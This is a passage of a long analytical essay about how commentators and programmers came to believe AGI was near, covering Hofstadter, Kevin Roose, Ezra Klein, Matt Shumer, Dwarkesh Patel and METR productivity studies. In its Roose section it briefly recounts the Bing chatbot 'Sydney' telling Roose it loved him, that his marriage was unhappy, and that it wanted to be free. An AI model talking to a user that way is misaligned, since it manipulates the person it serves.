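Some of the essay is consistent with the podcast. A model can write badly today and still be on its way to surpassing people, and fakery is dangerous whether or not the faker is intelligent. His remarks about ideas are harder to reconcile. In the podcast he reasoned from meaning to ideas and from ideas to thinking, but in the essay he described the models as merely recycling phrases. He might distinguish having ideas from having original ones. More likely he was of two minds, and his answer depended on whether he was considering the pace of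 progress or reading bad prose with his name on it.

Brooks does not mention the essay, but it changed how the AI news site The Decoder presented the story in *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). On July 4, the site had announced that Hofstadter was "on the side of the AI doomers". Five days later, its editors put a summary of the new essay above the old article, so readers now see his criticism before the report of his change of mind.

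Hofstadter has continued to say both kinds of thing. Somers, who had profiled him twelve years earlier, says in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (The New Yorker, 2025) that GPT-4 "produced Hofstadter's conversion moment", and quotes him as saying that the models could be said to think "in a somewhat alien way". Somers also uses the word "conversion" for his own change of mind, which came from using AI as a programmer. At the end of the article, Hofstadter sounds disappointed and frightened, and says he now wants creativity "to remain a mystery".

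But Hofstadter has also received dozens of emails from people who believe their chatbot has become conscious. Marcus printed one of Hofstadter's replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter told the sender that he saw nothing in the chatbot's text that resembled "genuine thinking", and that it sounded emptier the more he read. The reply shows that "Hofstadter now believes machines think" is too simple, but not that he had converted back, because he was judging passages about consciousness that people had coaxed out of a model.

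### What the retellings left out

The story became sharper because each writer in this chain chose the most striking lines and had less room for the rest, though nobody made up a quotation. Brooks, The Decoder and the forum contributor all repeat Hofstadter's remark that AI may become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, but leave out his remark that the models still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. Gwern's excerpts begin just after the false proof about odd numbers. After Brooks's column came out, one of Hofstadter's former graduate students posted it to another forum under the heading *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I*, without mentioning 2014. The BBC's headline about Bengio feeling "lost" simplified his meaning in the same way.

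Hofstadter also retold someone else's story when he told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Hinton said part of him regretted his life's work. He offered this as a sign of how serious things were. He did not mention, and may not have known, that Hinton had told another interviewer that he didn't really have regrets.

Exaggerating someone's earlier skepticism matters because readers judge the strength of evidence by how far it moved that person. Suppose that in 2023 Hofstadter thought there was a 60% chance of machines overtaking people within 20 years, though he gave no such figure. If he had put it at 5% in 2018, his odds rose from 1:19 to 3:2, a factor of about 28. If he was already at 35%, the factor is less than 3. A reader who knew only Brooks's version could easily assume something like the first case and treat ChatGPT as evidence about ten times as strong as in the second.

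## Kevin Roose, 2025: a reporter states what he believes

David Brooks moved a little toward belief in 2023 because a scientist he admired had done so. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the same newspaper, went much further in a March 2025 column, in which he cited mostly people who build AI. Buchman's reading notes, *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I*, keep the column's original headline, which uses San Francisco slang for sensing that AGI is close. The Oman Observer reprinted the column under a plainer headline, *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

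### Eight beliefs

The column opens with eight paragraphs that each begin "I believe". In order, Roose believes that:

- AI has begun to surpass people in fields such as mathematics, coding and medical diagnosis.
- At least one company will claim to have built AGI very soon, probably in 2026 or 2027.
- People will argue about whether it is "real" AGI, and the argument mostly won't matter.
- Within a decade, powerful AI will be worth trillions of dollars and will shift power toward the countries that control it.
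- Most people and institutions are unprepared.
- Hardened skeptics are wrong, and they give people a false sense of security.
- Whether AGI turns out well or badly, it raises questions that nobody can answer yet.
- The time to start preparing is now.

Roose's list has the form of a religious creed, which he would have recognized, since his first book describes a semester he spent undercover at an evangelical college. Every item has the same grammar, which makes their differences easy to miss. Anyone can check whether AI beats people at some kinds of mathematics, but the claim that AGI is close is a forecast, the claim that skeptics are wrong is a judgment of other people, and the claim that everyone should prepare is advice.

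The forecast is also more cautious than it looks. Roose predicts only that a company will *claim* to have built AGI, and a company can make that claim at any time. Later in the column, though, he imagines AGI itself arriving "a decade later than I expect — in 2036, rather than 2026". Only his third belief, that disputes over the claim won't matter, connects the two, and he asserts it without argument.

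After stating his beliefs, Roose presents his credentials. He says he is a journalist who has spent a lot of time talking to engineers, investors and researchers, not a starry-eyed futurist or an investor. He sympathizes with readers who see AI junk on Facebook or deal with a clumsy customer service chatbot and can't believe that AI will take over the world. "I used to scoff at the idea, too," he writes. "But I've come to believe that I was wrong."

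Roose tells the whole conversion story in those two sentences. He doesn't say when he scoffed or what made him stop, and he describes no period of resistance. The word "too" is probably the most persuasive part, because with it Roose identifies himself with doubtful readers just before he explains why he changed his mind.

### What he saw and what others told him

Roose says a few things changed his mind, starting with the alarm of insiders. He quotes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all expected AGI or something like it within a few years. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, told him that belief in AGI this decade had become "a near-consensus" over the past year or two. Roose says that when he covered social media in 2010, by contrast, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps might cause chaos. He concedes that AI executives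 profit from hype, but says independent experts agree with them, including Hinton, Bengio and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser.

The contrast with social media is some evidence that the insiders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right about dates. Roose himself gave a reason later that year, when he told Jasmine Sun, a writer helping him with a book, that many people go into AI because they grew up reading about it, so the field may "select for people who have this grandiose way of thinking". If so, many insiders expected AGI before they had any inside information. Suppose that 90% of them would say AGI was near if it was, and that 60% would say so even if it wasn't. Hearing one insider say it should then multiply a listener's odds that AGI is near by only 1.5. Brundage's remark is more informative than the executives' forecasts because it describes people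 changing their minds, although colleagues can also persuade one another.

Roose finds the models' improvement just as persuasive. The table shows how he knew about the column's main evidence and which claim each item supports.

| Evidence | How Roose knew | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps him prepare for interviews, summarize papers and build small apps | His own use | AI is useful |
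| OpenAI's o1 scored 74% on a set of competition mathematics problems; its earlier GPT-4o scored 9% | Test scores | AI is improving fast |
| A quarter of the start-ups in one accelerator's latest group use AI to write nearly all their code | A partner at the accelerator | AI is useful |
| ChatGPT's research reports are at least as good as the median human researcher's | His colleague Ezra Klein | AI is useful |
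| AGI or something like it is one to five years away | Heads of AI companies | AGI is near |

Roose could tell from his own experience that AI had become useful to him and was much better than a few years earlier. He also draws on experience when he says that nobody who regularly uses these systems for serious work could plausibly think progress has stopped. But this experience can't show how much further the models have to go, and for that he relies on what others told him.

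His last reason is that preparing too much is better than preparing too little. He lists this among the things that persuaded him, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near. It makes the column harder to reject, though, because a reader who thinks his dates are ten years too early can still agree with his conclusion.

### The record of his doubt

Roose rarely scoffed at AI in his earlier columns. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, he described becoming obsessed with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from descriptions, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022). He had used GPT-3 to write a book review the year before. He reported that many experts now thought major changes were "right around the corner".

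Roose was already relying on people who worked on AI or studied it closely. One of them, the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra, had raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% in two years. That well-documented change of mind was Cotra's, not Roose's. He told readers that he wasn't asking them to take a side. He came closest to scoffing in an aside that politicians needn't stoke fears of "an A.I. apocalypse, Andrew Yang-style", a reference to the former presidential candidate.

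Karpf, a self-described skeptic, thought Roose had already gone too far. On the day the column appeared, he responded with *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, complaining that technology journalists seemed convinced "The Future is about to arrive". Roose's *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (December 2022) ran above the line "AI comes of age, and we may not be ready", which is close to the fifth belief Roose stated in 2025.

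His column of February 2023 is much more like a conversion story. The week before, Roose had written that Microsoft's new Bing, which had a chatbot built in, had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He then talked to the chatbot for two hours on the night of Valentine's Day. When he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, it wrote about wanting to be free and alive. Later it said that its name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he wasn't happily married.

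In *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), reprinted in The Irish Times, Roose describes himself as "not prone to falling for slick AI hype". He recalls rolling his eyes at Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had said a chatbot was sentient. After testing Sydney, Roose had trouble sleeping and felt that AI "had crossed a threshold".

This story has a doubter and a turning event, but Roose's doubt was about sentience, and he still had it the next day. He had thought that chatbots' worst fault was getting facts wrong. Now he feared that they would learn to manipulate people and might eventually act dangerously themselves, but he said almost nothing about when AGI would come.

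Roose described the night more casually to Sun, saying he was "goofing off" in his office, sent the transcript to his editors because he thought they would enjoy it, and went to bed. By morning they wanted to publish it, and he wrote the column in 45 minutes. He may well have been amused and frightened, but his editors seem to have recognized a turning event before he did. He doesn't mention Sydney in the 2025 column.

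The 2025 column therefore restates a long-held view with more force. In 2022 Roose quoted other people's forecasts and stayed out of the argument, but in 2025 he gave his own dates and told readers that the hardened skeptics were wrong. His website now says the later column is about why "we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously", which would also fairly describe the earlier one. He may still have scoffed before 2022, or at a stronger idea, such as machines taking over the world.

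### Klein's callers

Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist and podcast host at the *Times*, also announced in March 2025 that AGI was coming. In his introduction to *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a *Times* interview with Buchanan, Klein wrote that it would arrive "in just a couple of years", then added, "That's what people tell me." "Person after person" from the AI laboratories and from government had told him so.

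Klein knew that listeners might distrust people who worked for AI companies. Belshaw, in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, quotes him pointing out that the labs weren't paying Buchanan to say this. But Buchanan was also one of the people who had contacted Klein. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away has little reason to contact a columnist about it, so nearly everyone Klein heard from would probably have thought the matter urgent, whether or not most experts did.

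Klein at least makes clear that his belief rests on testimony, so readers can decide how far to trust it. Roose's column mixes testimony with his own experience. Some of that testimony is the same as Klein's, since Roose cites both Klein and Buchanan.

### Max Read on the hype cycle

Max Read, a journalist who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, answered Klein and several like-minded writers in an essay that March, shortly before Roose's column appeared. In April the Columbia Journalism Review asked him about Klein's and Roose's predictions in the interview *Q&A* (2025). Read acknowledged in *the ai backlash backlash* that models had become much more reliable since 2022, and said he used them to transcribe audio and to find words on the tip of his tongue.

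Read described a cycle in opinion about AI. Through most of 2023, the loudest commentators predicted upheaval within months. The upheaval didn't come, many of the first AI products were bad, and people turned against the technology. By early 2025, well-known columnists were objecting to that hostility. Read found it hard to tell whom they were answering. Casey Newton, Roose's podcast co-host, named one critic but then admitted that the man didn't quite hold the view in question, and Klein named nobody.

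Roose names none of his "hardened AI skeptics" either. Read told CJR that the leading technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". He suggested that Roose probably got abuse whenever he posted about AI, which would make it easy for Roose to imagine he was confronting one particular kind of skepticism. If Read is right, the column makes Roose's position seem less widely shared than it was.

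Read objected to relying on insiders because they had "been whispering stuff like this for years", and he concluded that even the smartest people in the industry had little credibility on timelines. Roose does leave a gap here, since he doesn't report how any of his sources' past forecasts turned out, though Read doesn't report this either. Read also wrote that evidence was growing that progress was slowing, which is hard to reconcile with the test scores in Roose's column.

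Read also wanted journalists to stop using the term AGI. It has no accepted test, and people use it for anything from a better chatbot to the end of the world. Under a contract that Read describes, OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. Talk of AGI also helps AI companies raise money. Read argued that journalists should keep some distance from the people they cover, and that reporters who say AGI is coming "become part of the industry". He thought the term also did harm by turning a gradual process into a single "messianic event" that people can only wait for.

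Roose in effect answers with his third belief, that debates over the definition of AGI mostly won't matter. But software that does office work and a machine that outthinks everyone would lead to very different worlds, so Read is right that readers need to know which one is supposed to be near. Read's point about money is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't apply in the same way to Hinton, who had left Google.

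### Defector on what "useful" is made to prove

The sports and culture site Defector published a much angrier reply, *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*. Roose had written on Bluesky that you can't be "a serious critic" of AI "if you're in denial about how useful it is". The essay calls this true but hardly worth saying, because nobody really denies that AI has some uses. It argues that Roose wants to put larger claims beyond dispute: that the technology really is intelligent, that it is a profound advance, that it is the future, and that sensible people should adopt it. Anyone who rejects one of these claims then looks like someone who denies the obvious.

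This may be unfair to the Bluesky post, which could mean only that critics should try the tools. It fits the column better, because a reader who has found a chatbot helpful at work can confirm what Roose says about usefulness, and may then trust what he says about AGI, which the reader can't check.

The Defector writer is too quick to say that nobody denies AI's uses. Bacharach (2026), in *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, reports that some extreme skeptics still deny them, and says these skeptics are wrong. While reviewing Roose's later book, Bacharach had ChatGPT compile a list of the people in it. He was pleased with this kind of help but still thought the public was right to be deeply suspicious of the industry.

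The writer also complains that Roose promoted cryptocurrency and NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership, before he promoted AI. The writer admits to suspecting that Roose treats every opinion as a bet on who will win, backs the rich and powerful, and expects their victory to vindicate him. Even if that were true, it would not be evidence about whether AGI is near. Roose's record on cryptocurrency matters more. Praise from someone who is often enthusiastic about new technology is weak evidence and would seem much stronger from a former scoffer, so it matters that Roose's scoffing is so hard to find. It would have helped if a prominent believer had explained, as Read asked, why AI would deliver what was promised when cryptocurrency had not.

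### Roose's replies and his book

Roose had expected some of this. He wrote in the column that journalists who take AI seriously risk "getting mocked as gullible dupes or industry shills", and Read quotes him complaining of a "social penalty". His willingness to be mocked suggests he was sincere, but he also stood to gain, because within a few months he was writing a book about the race to build AGI.

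He did give his critics a hearing. On an episode of *Hard Fork*, the podcast he hosted with Newton, he and Newton asked several researchers and writers, including Read, whether the two of them hyped AI too much, according to The New York Times' episode notes. Another guest was Brian Merchant, who writes about workers' resistance to technology. In Blood in the Machine's *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, Merchant recalls urging the hosts to invite more critics. Roose joked that he would if he could give Merchant a cattle brand reading "FEEL THE AGI".

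Roose was more guarded with Sun than in the column. He said that if you believe people are building synthetic brains that will overpower human ones, the work is far more important than the Industrial Revolution, but he added, "I'm not saying that I buy that." This doesn't contradict the creed, in which he predicts machines that match people at most mental tasks but never says they will overpower anyone. Still, few readers of the column would have guessed he had this reservation. He also objected to skeptics who dismiss belief in AI as a religion, though he saw similarities in the sense of community.

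Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* came out in October 2026, by which time he was writing for *The Atlantic*. It draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its publisher describes it as the story of AGI told by those who are building it or trying to stop it. Roose still relied on insiders, but he had begun to treat their beliefs as a subject. Another description of the book mentions "messianic claims, cult-like dynamics", and NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) introduced it in similar terms.

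Between his 2025 column and his book, Roose became surer that the change he predicted was real. In the column he wrote that "we are losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence", and in the book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews (2026), he writes of a decade in which "the human monopoly on intelligence ended". He also became more worried. In 2025 he thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be good or bad for humanity, but by the end of the book he is concerned that "we are running out of time" to align these machines with human values. This change is much better documented than the one from scoffing to belief, because readers can look up both statements. His worry may not be entirely new, since he had already written in 2023, after his conversation with Sydney, that AI might one day carry out dangerous acts of its own.

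## Programmers, 2025–2026: conversion by using the tool

Unlike Kevin Roose, who mostly took other people's word that AGI was near, the programmers who changed their minds in the winter of 2025–26 had watched AI do their own work and were qualified to judge the result. Many of them were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.5 model, released in November 2025.

### Nolan Lawson's two posts

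In his January 2026 post *AI tribalism*, Lawson says that a year earlier he thought language models were "amusing toys" and unsuitable for real software development. Claude Code now writes about 90% of his code.

His old objection was partly practical and partly social. He types fast, and the suggestions in his code editor were slower and buggier than his own work. The loudest enthusiasts had recently been selling NFTs, managers seemed to want programmers to learn the tools as a step toward replacing them, and the best engineers he knew were unimpressed.

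He writes that "some threshold was reached" in 2025, and he doesn't know whether to credit Opus 4.5, a training method or the design of Claude Code. No single task changed his mind, but more and more often it made no sense to type code himself when he could write a specification, refine it with Claude and leave the rest to the agent. Claude still makes dumb mistakes, but another AI tool finds bugs he would have missed, and Claude then fixes them.

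*AI ambivalence*, which Lawson wrote in the spring of 2025, months before Opus 4.5, describes an intermediate stage. He writes that he has a master's degree in computational linguistics and had long doubted that statistics could come close to human intelligence, but that he had tried Claude Code and found it "way more capable than I would ever have expected". He complained mainly that it took the joy out of programming and made him feel like a babysitter. His later post goes almost straight from "toys" to 90%, which makes the change look more sudden than it was, because he had already accepted in the spring that the tool was powerful, before he handed over most of his work to it.

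His conclusion is only about programming. He argues that models could transform it without improving further, because more agents can check the first agent's work. He makes no forecast about AGI and says that nobody knows anything. In a comment under the 2025 post, he wrote that he did not think these tools approached human intelligence but wasn't sure it mattered, since a plane flies without flapping its wings.

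### A name and a price

Martin Fowler's *November Inflection* is a dictionary-style entry from May 2026 rather than a conversion story. Fowler mentions no earlier doubt of his own and no task that overcame it. He names the turning point and borrows Willison's explanation that small improvements can carry a model across "an invisible capability line", after which many harder problems become solvable. Even here the date is a little uncertain, since Fowler pairs Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Willison pairs it with GPT-5.1. The shared name probably also simplifies people's memories, since someone who changed their mind over a whole year, as Lawson did, can now say that it happened in November.

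Paul Ford, who used to run the software consultancy Postlight, wrote an essay for the *New York Times* in February 2026 called "The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived". In passages excerpted by Willison (2026), Ford says that AI coding tools had been useful but "halting and clumsy". So he was surprised rather than converted the previous November, when Claude Code began to run for an hour at a time and produce whole websites and apps that were "flawed, but credible". He has since finished side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer.

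Ford once estimated software costs professionally, so he can put prices on what he saw. He would have paid someone $25,000 to rebuild his personal website. In 2021, he would have charged $350,000 to clean up a friend's large data set, enough to cover a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of work. He now pays $200 a month for Claude.

These prices show how much the cost of such work has fallen, but not how much the work was worth. Ford's website had stayed messy and the side projects had gone undone for ten years, presumably because nobody needed the work very much.

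Ford concludes that disruption has arrived in software. He later explained, in a passage Willison also posted, that he wrote the essay because he worried that "normal people are not able to see it" and wanted them to be prepared.

### Accepting the tools without liking them

Ford calls himself "annoyingly excited", although he says the people he loves hate AI. Stephen Brennan, who fixes bugs in the Linux operating system, agrees that coding agents are "actually getting good" but isn't excited at all. *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* (Brennan, 2026) says he stops enjoying himself whenever he uses a coding agent.

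He explains that people are glad to automate a task when they care only about the result. He uses a dishwasher because he wants clean dishes, but he crochets blankets he could buy cheaply because he likes making them. He writes software largely to understand it, and an agent removes that part. He will use agents for boring code and expects never to love them.

Lawson also told a commenter that he struggled to feel exuberant, because he found many AI boosters smug and was terrified of what was happening to his field. Another commenter admitted that some people find AI useful, but refused on principle to use it until there was no other choice.

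These programmers could all agree on what the tools can do and still feel differently about it, depending on what they wanted from programming. A convert's excitement is therefore weak evidence of how good the tool is.

### Newport's survey

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, surveyed more than 300 software developers that winter. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, he writes that "the majority" described shifting from writing code to instructing agents, but gives no percentage. Summify's *Did the AI Job Apocalypse Just Begin?*, a summary of his podcast from March 2026, reports that about 45% of respondents produced most of their code with an agent. Both can be true if some developers had shifted but still wrote more than half of their code themselves.

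Newport doesn't explain how he found these developers. One commenter says he was among those who "wrote to you about how much I love building things with Claude Code", so at least some were probably readers who chose to reply. Newport is critical of AI hype, so his readers may be more skeptical than most programmers, but people with a dramatic story are more likely to send it in. The survey is good evidence that many programmers had such a story, but it is a poor guide to what share of the profession did. And the engineer whose conversion opens the essay has since gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

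A larger survey by JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. That figure includes people who only accept an occasional suggestion, so it doesn't measure how many developers changed their minds about AI. Some doubters also have reasons to keep quiet. Willison notes that an Apple engineer who missed writing code by hand asked an interviewer not to name him because he feared getting into trouble.

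### Matt Shumer's leap

Lawson, Ford and Brennan wrote mostly about software, but *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026) goes much further. Matt Shumer posted the essay to X on 10 February. *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported more than 55 million views within about a day, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of over 80 million. The numbers come from X's counter, which Qoshe's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) calls "not-always-reliable".

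Shumer stands to gain if readers believe him. He runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool called HyperWrite, and he invests in AI companies. In the shorter version that Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI*, he urges readers to pay for the best models and to follow him on X to learn which ones those are.

He was never a skeptic, and says he has always adopted AI tools early. In the essay, he gives up the "polite, cocktail-party version" of his views that he used to tell friends. But he borrows much of the rest of the conversion story. He reports a shock, tells readers who found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 that they were right at the time, and asks them to try again for an hour a day.

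His evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to a finished product that the agent has tested by clicking its buttons. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he writes. He says that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened to them, yet he also predicts that everyone else is "next". Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt* (2026) summarizes his reasoning: "where software has gone, the other learned professions will follow."

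Moore makes a similar leap. In November 2025 an agent took three hours to turn a one-paragraph request into working code for a music-teaching tool, a job that would have taken Moore a week. By the end of the article Moore calls AI a change on the scale of the industrial revolution and fears human extinction. To support this, Moore quotes lines attributed to Stephen Hawking that came from a death metal song. Moore leaves the argument about society for a later article.

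### What the leap needs

Shumer's experience doesn't seem to have been typical of programmers, as it would have to be to support his step from "this tool does my work" to "it will soon do everyone's". To check, Lee (2026) interviewed more than a dozen programmers and managers for *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession*, and found that people still had to decide on the overall design, write detailed instructions and verify the code. According to Summify's *Has AI Changed Work Forever?*, Newport went through 250 programmers' accounts and found that leaving an agent alone for four hours was not the norm. Lee still thought Shumer was right that something big was happening. A manager of 20 programmers told him that they were submitting more than twice as many software updates as a year before.

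For faster coding to save much time, writing code also has to be most of a programmer's job. Brennan says his job is mainly reading code and working out what is wrong. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites monitoring data in which the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. A tool that made coding instantaneous would free only that 11% for that developer, unless it also took over some of the meetings, planning and debugging.

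The hardest premise to establish is that skill at code will carry over to other professions, and Wiblin questioned it. Kahn's main objection was that most work lacks the automatic tests that let a coding agent find and correct its own mistakes. AllMind's *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, a digest of Kahn's article of the same title, gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many occupations, on which human experts agreed with each other's grading only about 71% of the time. Moore, who raises the same objection, trusts the agent with code because automatic checks reject bad code, but knows of no equivalent checks for keeping live systems running and won't let an agent do that unsupervised.

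By later in 2026, AI had made great progress in mathematics as well as code. This is some evidence that its skill at coding carries over to other work, but Newport points out that mathematics is also a highly structured language with plenty of specialized training data. Writing proofs is much closer to coding than running a law firm is. Shumer mentions a law firm's managing partner who uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long. His testimony is more direct evidence about work outside coding than Shumer's apps are, but he is one enthusiastic user.

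Shumer's argument also depends on continued progress. He writes that if AI "even kind of works today" on a task, it will do that task nearly perfectly in six months. His original essay cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. These measurements are better evidence than one man's experience. Dubach gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 719 minutes, meaning tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. But METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is far from nearly perfect. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, complained that the essay lacked data on reliability and called it "weaponized hype".

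Recursive self-improvement would be another route from code to transformative AI, and it doesn't need AI to be good at law first. Shumer's original essay also relies on this route, citing OpenAI's statement that its GPT-5.3 Codex model was "instrumental in creating itself". Newport replied that progress comes from human researchers. That now looks too strong, because Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that frontier models were beginning to automate research, though people still chose the goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure. A model can contribute by helping to debug a training run long before it can design its successor alone.

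Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, accepted what Shumer said about AI's speed at complex tasks but called his other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer was milder afterwards, telling CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, which is sensible advice even if most of his premises are false.

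### How well programmers judge their own speed

People can easily be wrong even when they claim only that AI speeds up their own work. METR tested this claim in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. Willison explains that the programmers supplied tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment matters because people otherwise tend to use AI on the tasks that suit it.

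The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected to go faster, and Fortune reports that the slowdown surprised the researchers too. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

The tools have changed a lot since that slowdown was measured, so it may no longer hold. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

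METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, though METR had also cut the pay from $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Turning down paid work shows that someone sincerely believes in the tool, but the programmers in the first trial also sincerely believed that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

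Other methods give larger estimates but have weaker controls. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined work that seven METR staff members did with Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the agent made those tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. The analysis treats this as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower, partly because people don't use agents for everything.

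Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

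When a task becomes easier, people start doing things that weren't worth the effort before, which explains the gap between speed and value. The same applies to Ford's side projects. In a few evenings, he may have finished work that his old firm would have priced at $350,000, but gained far less than that from it. Armin Ronacher, a well-known developer, noticed this in himself after two months of barely sleeping and constantly prompting Claude. In a passage quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), he says he had felt great about many of the tools he built, then realized that he wasn't using them.

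## Dwarkesh Patel, 2025–2026: a doubter argues himself out of his doubts

Using AI changed the minds of Lawson and many other programmers, but it made Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, more doubtful. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce his show, and the experience had lengthened his AI timelines. In November 2026 he announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030. He credited months of debate and AI's progress in mathematics, which had led him to accept an argument about what AI could do for AI research.

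### What he doubted in 2025

Patel explained his doubts in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had asked models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays, and he rated them 5 out of 10. He complained mainly that they didn't get better with practice. A human editor notices small mistakes, learns what the audience likes, and is much more useful after six months. A model can take correction during a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

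Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel thought that without it, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him on the podcast that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled.

He also gave dates at which he would take an even bet on two abilities. He chose 2028 for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and 2032 for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the second to have enormous effects, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in every job at once, much as Hinton had argued. Such a model might become a superintelligence quite quickly.

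So Patel doubted only that all this would happen in the next few years. Even then he called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He thought AGI would come either this decade or much later, because the computing power used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year and could not keep growing that fast after 2030. A month later, the Limitless Podcast gave his chance of AGI by 2040 as 60%. If that figure and the bet on 2032 refer to roughly the same thing, he put the chance of AGI arriving at about 7% in each year up to 2032 and little more than 1% in each year from then to 2040.

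In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term", and by then he had another reason. AI companies were training models on many tasks with checkable answers to build in one skill after another. He argued that this approach was doomed if a machine that learned like a person was close, so he was confused by people who believed in both the approach and the imminent arrival of such a machine.

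### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. This estimate roughly matches what he had published. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects superintelligence soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

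He begins with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

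The doubling Patel cites is an uncertain estimate, and he leaves out the range. METR measured it on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 once METR includes models from other companies.

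METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment and was free to disclose which findings depended on redacted material, so its judgment deserves some weight. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

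Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this project, explains why a doubling would be more impressive than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and how efficiently researchers have learned to use that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so it must improve three times as fast.

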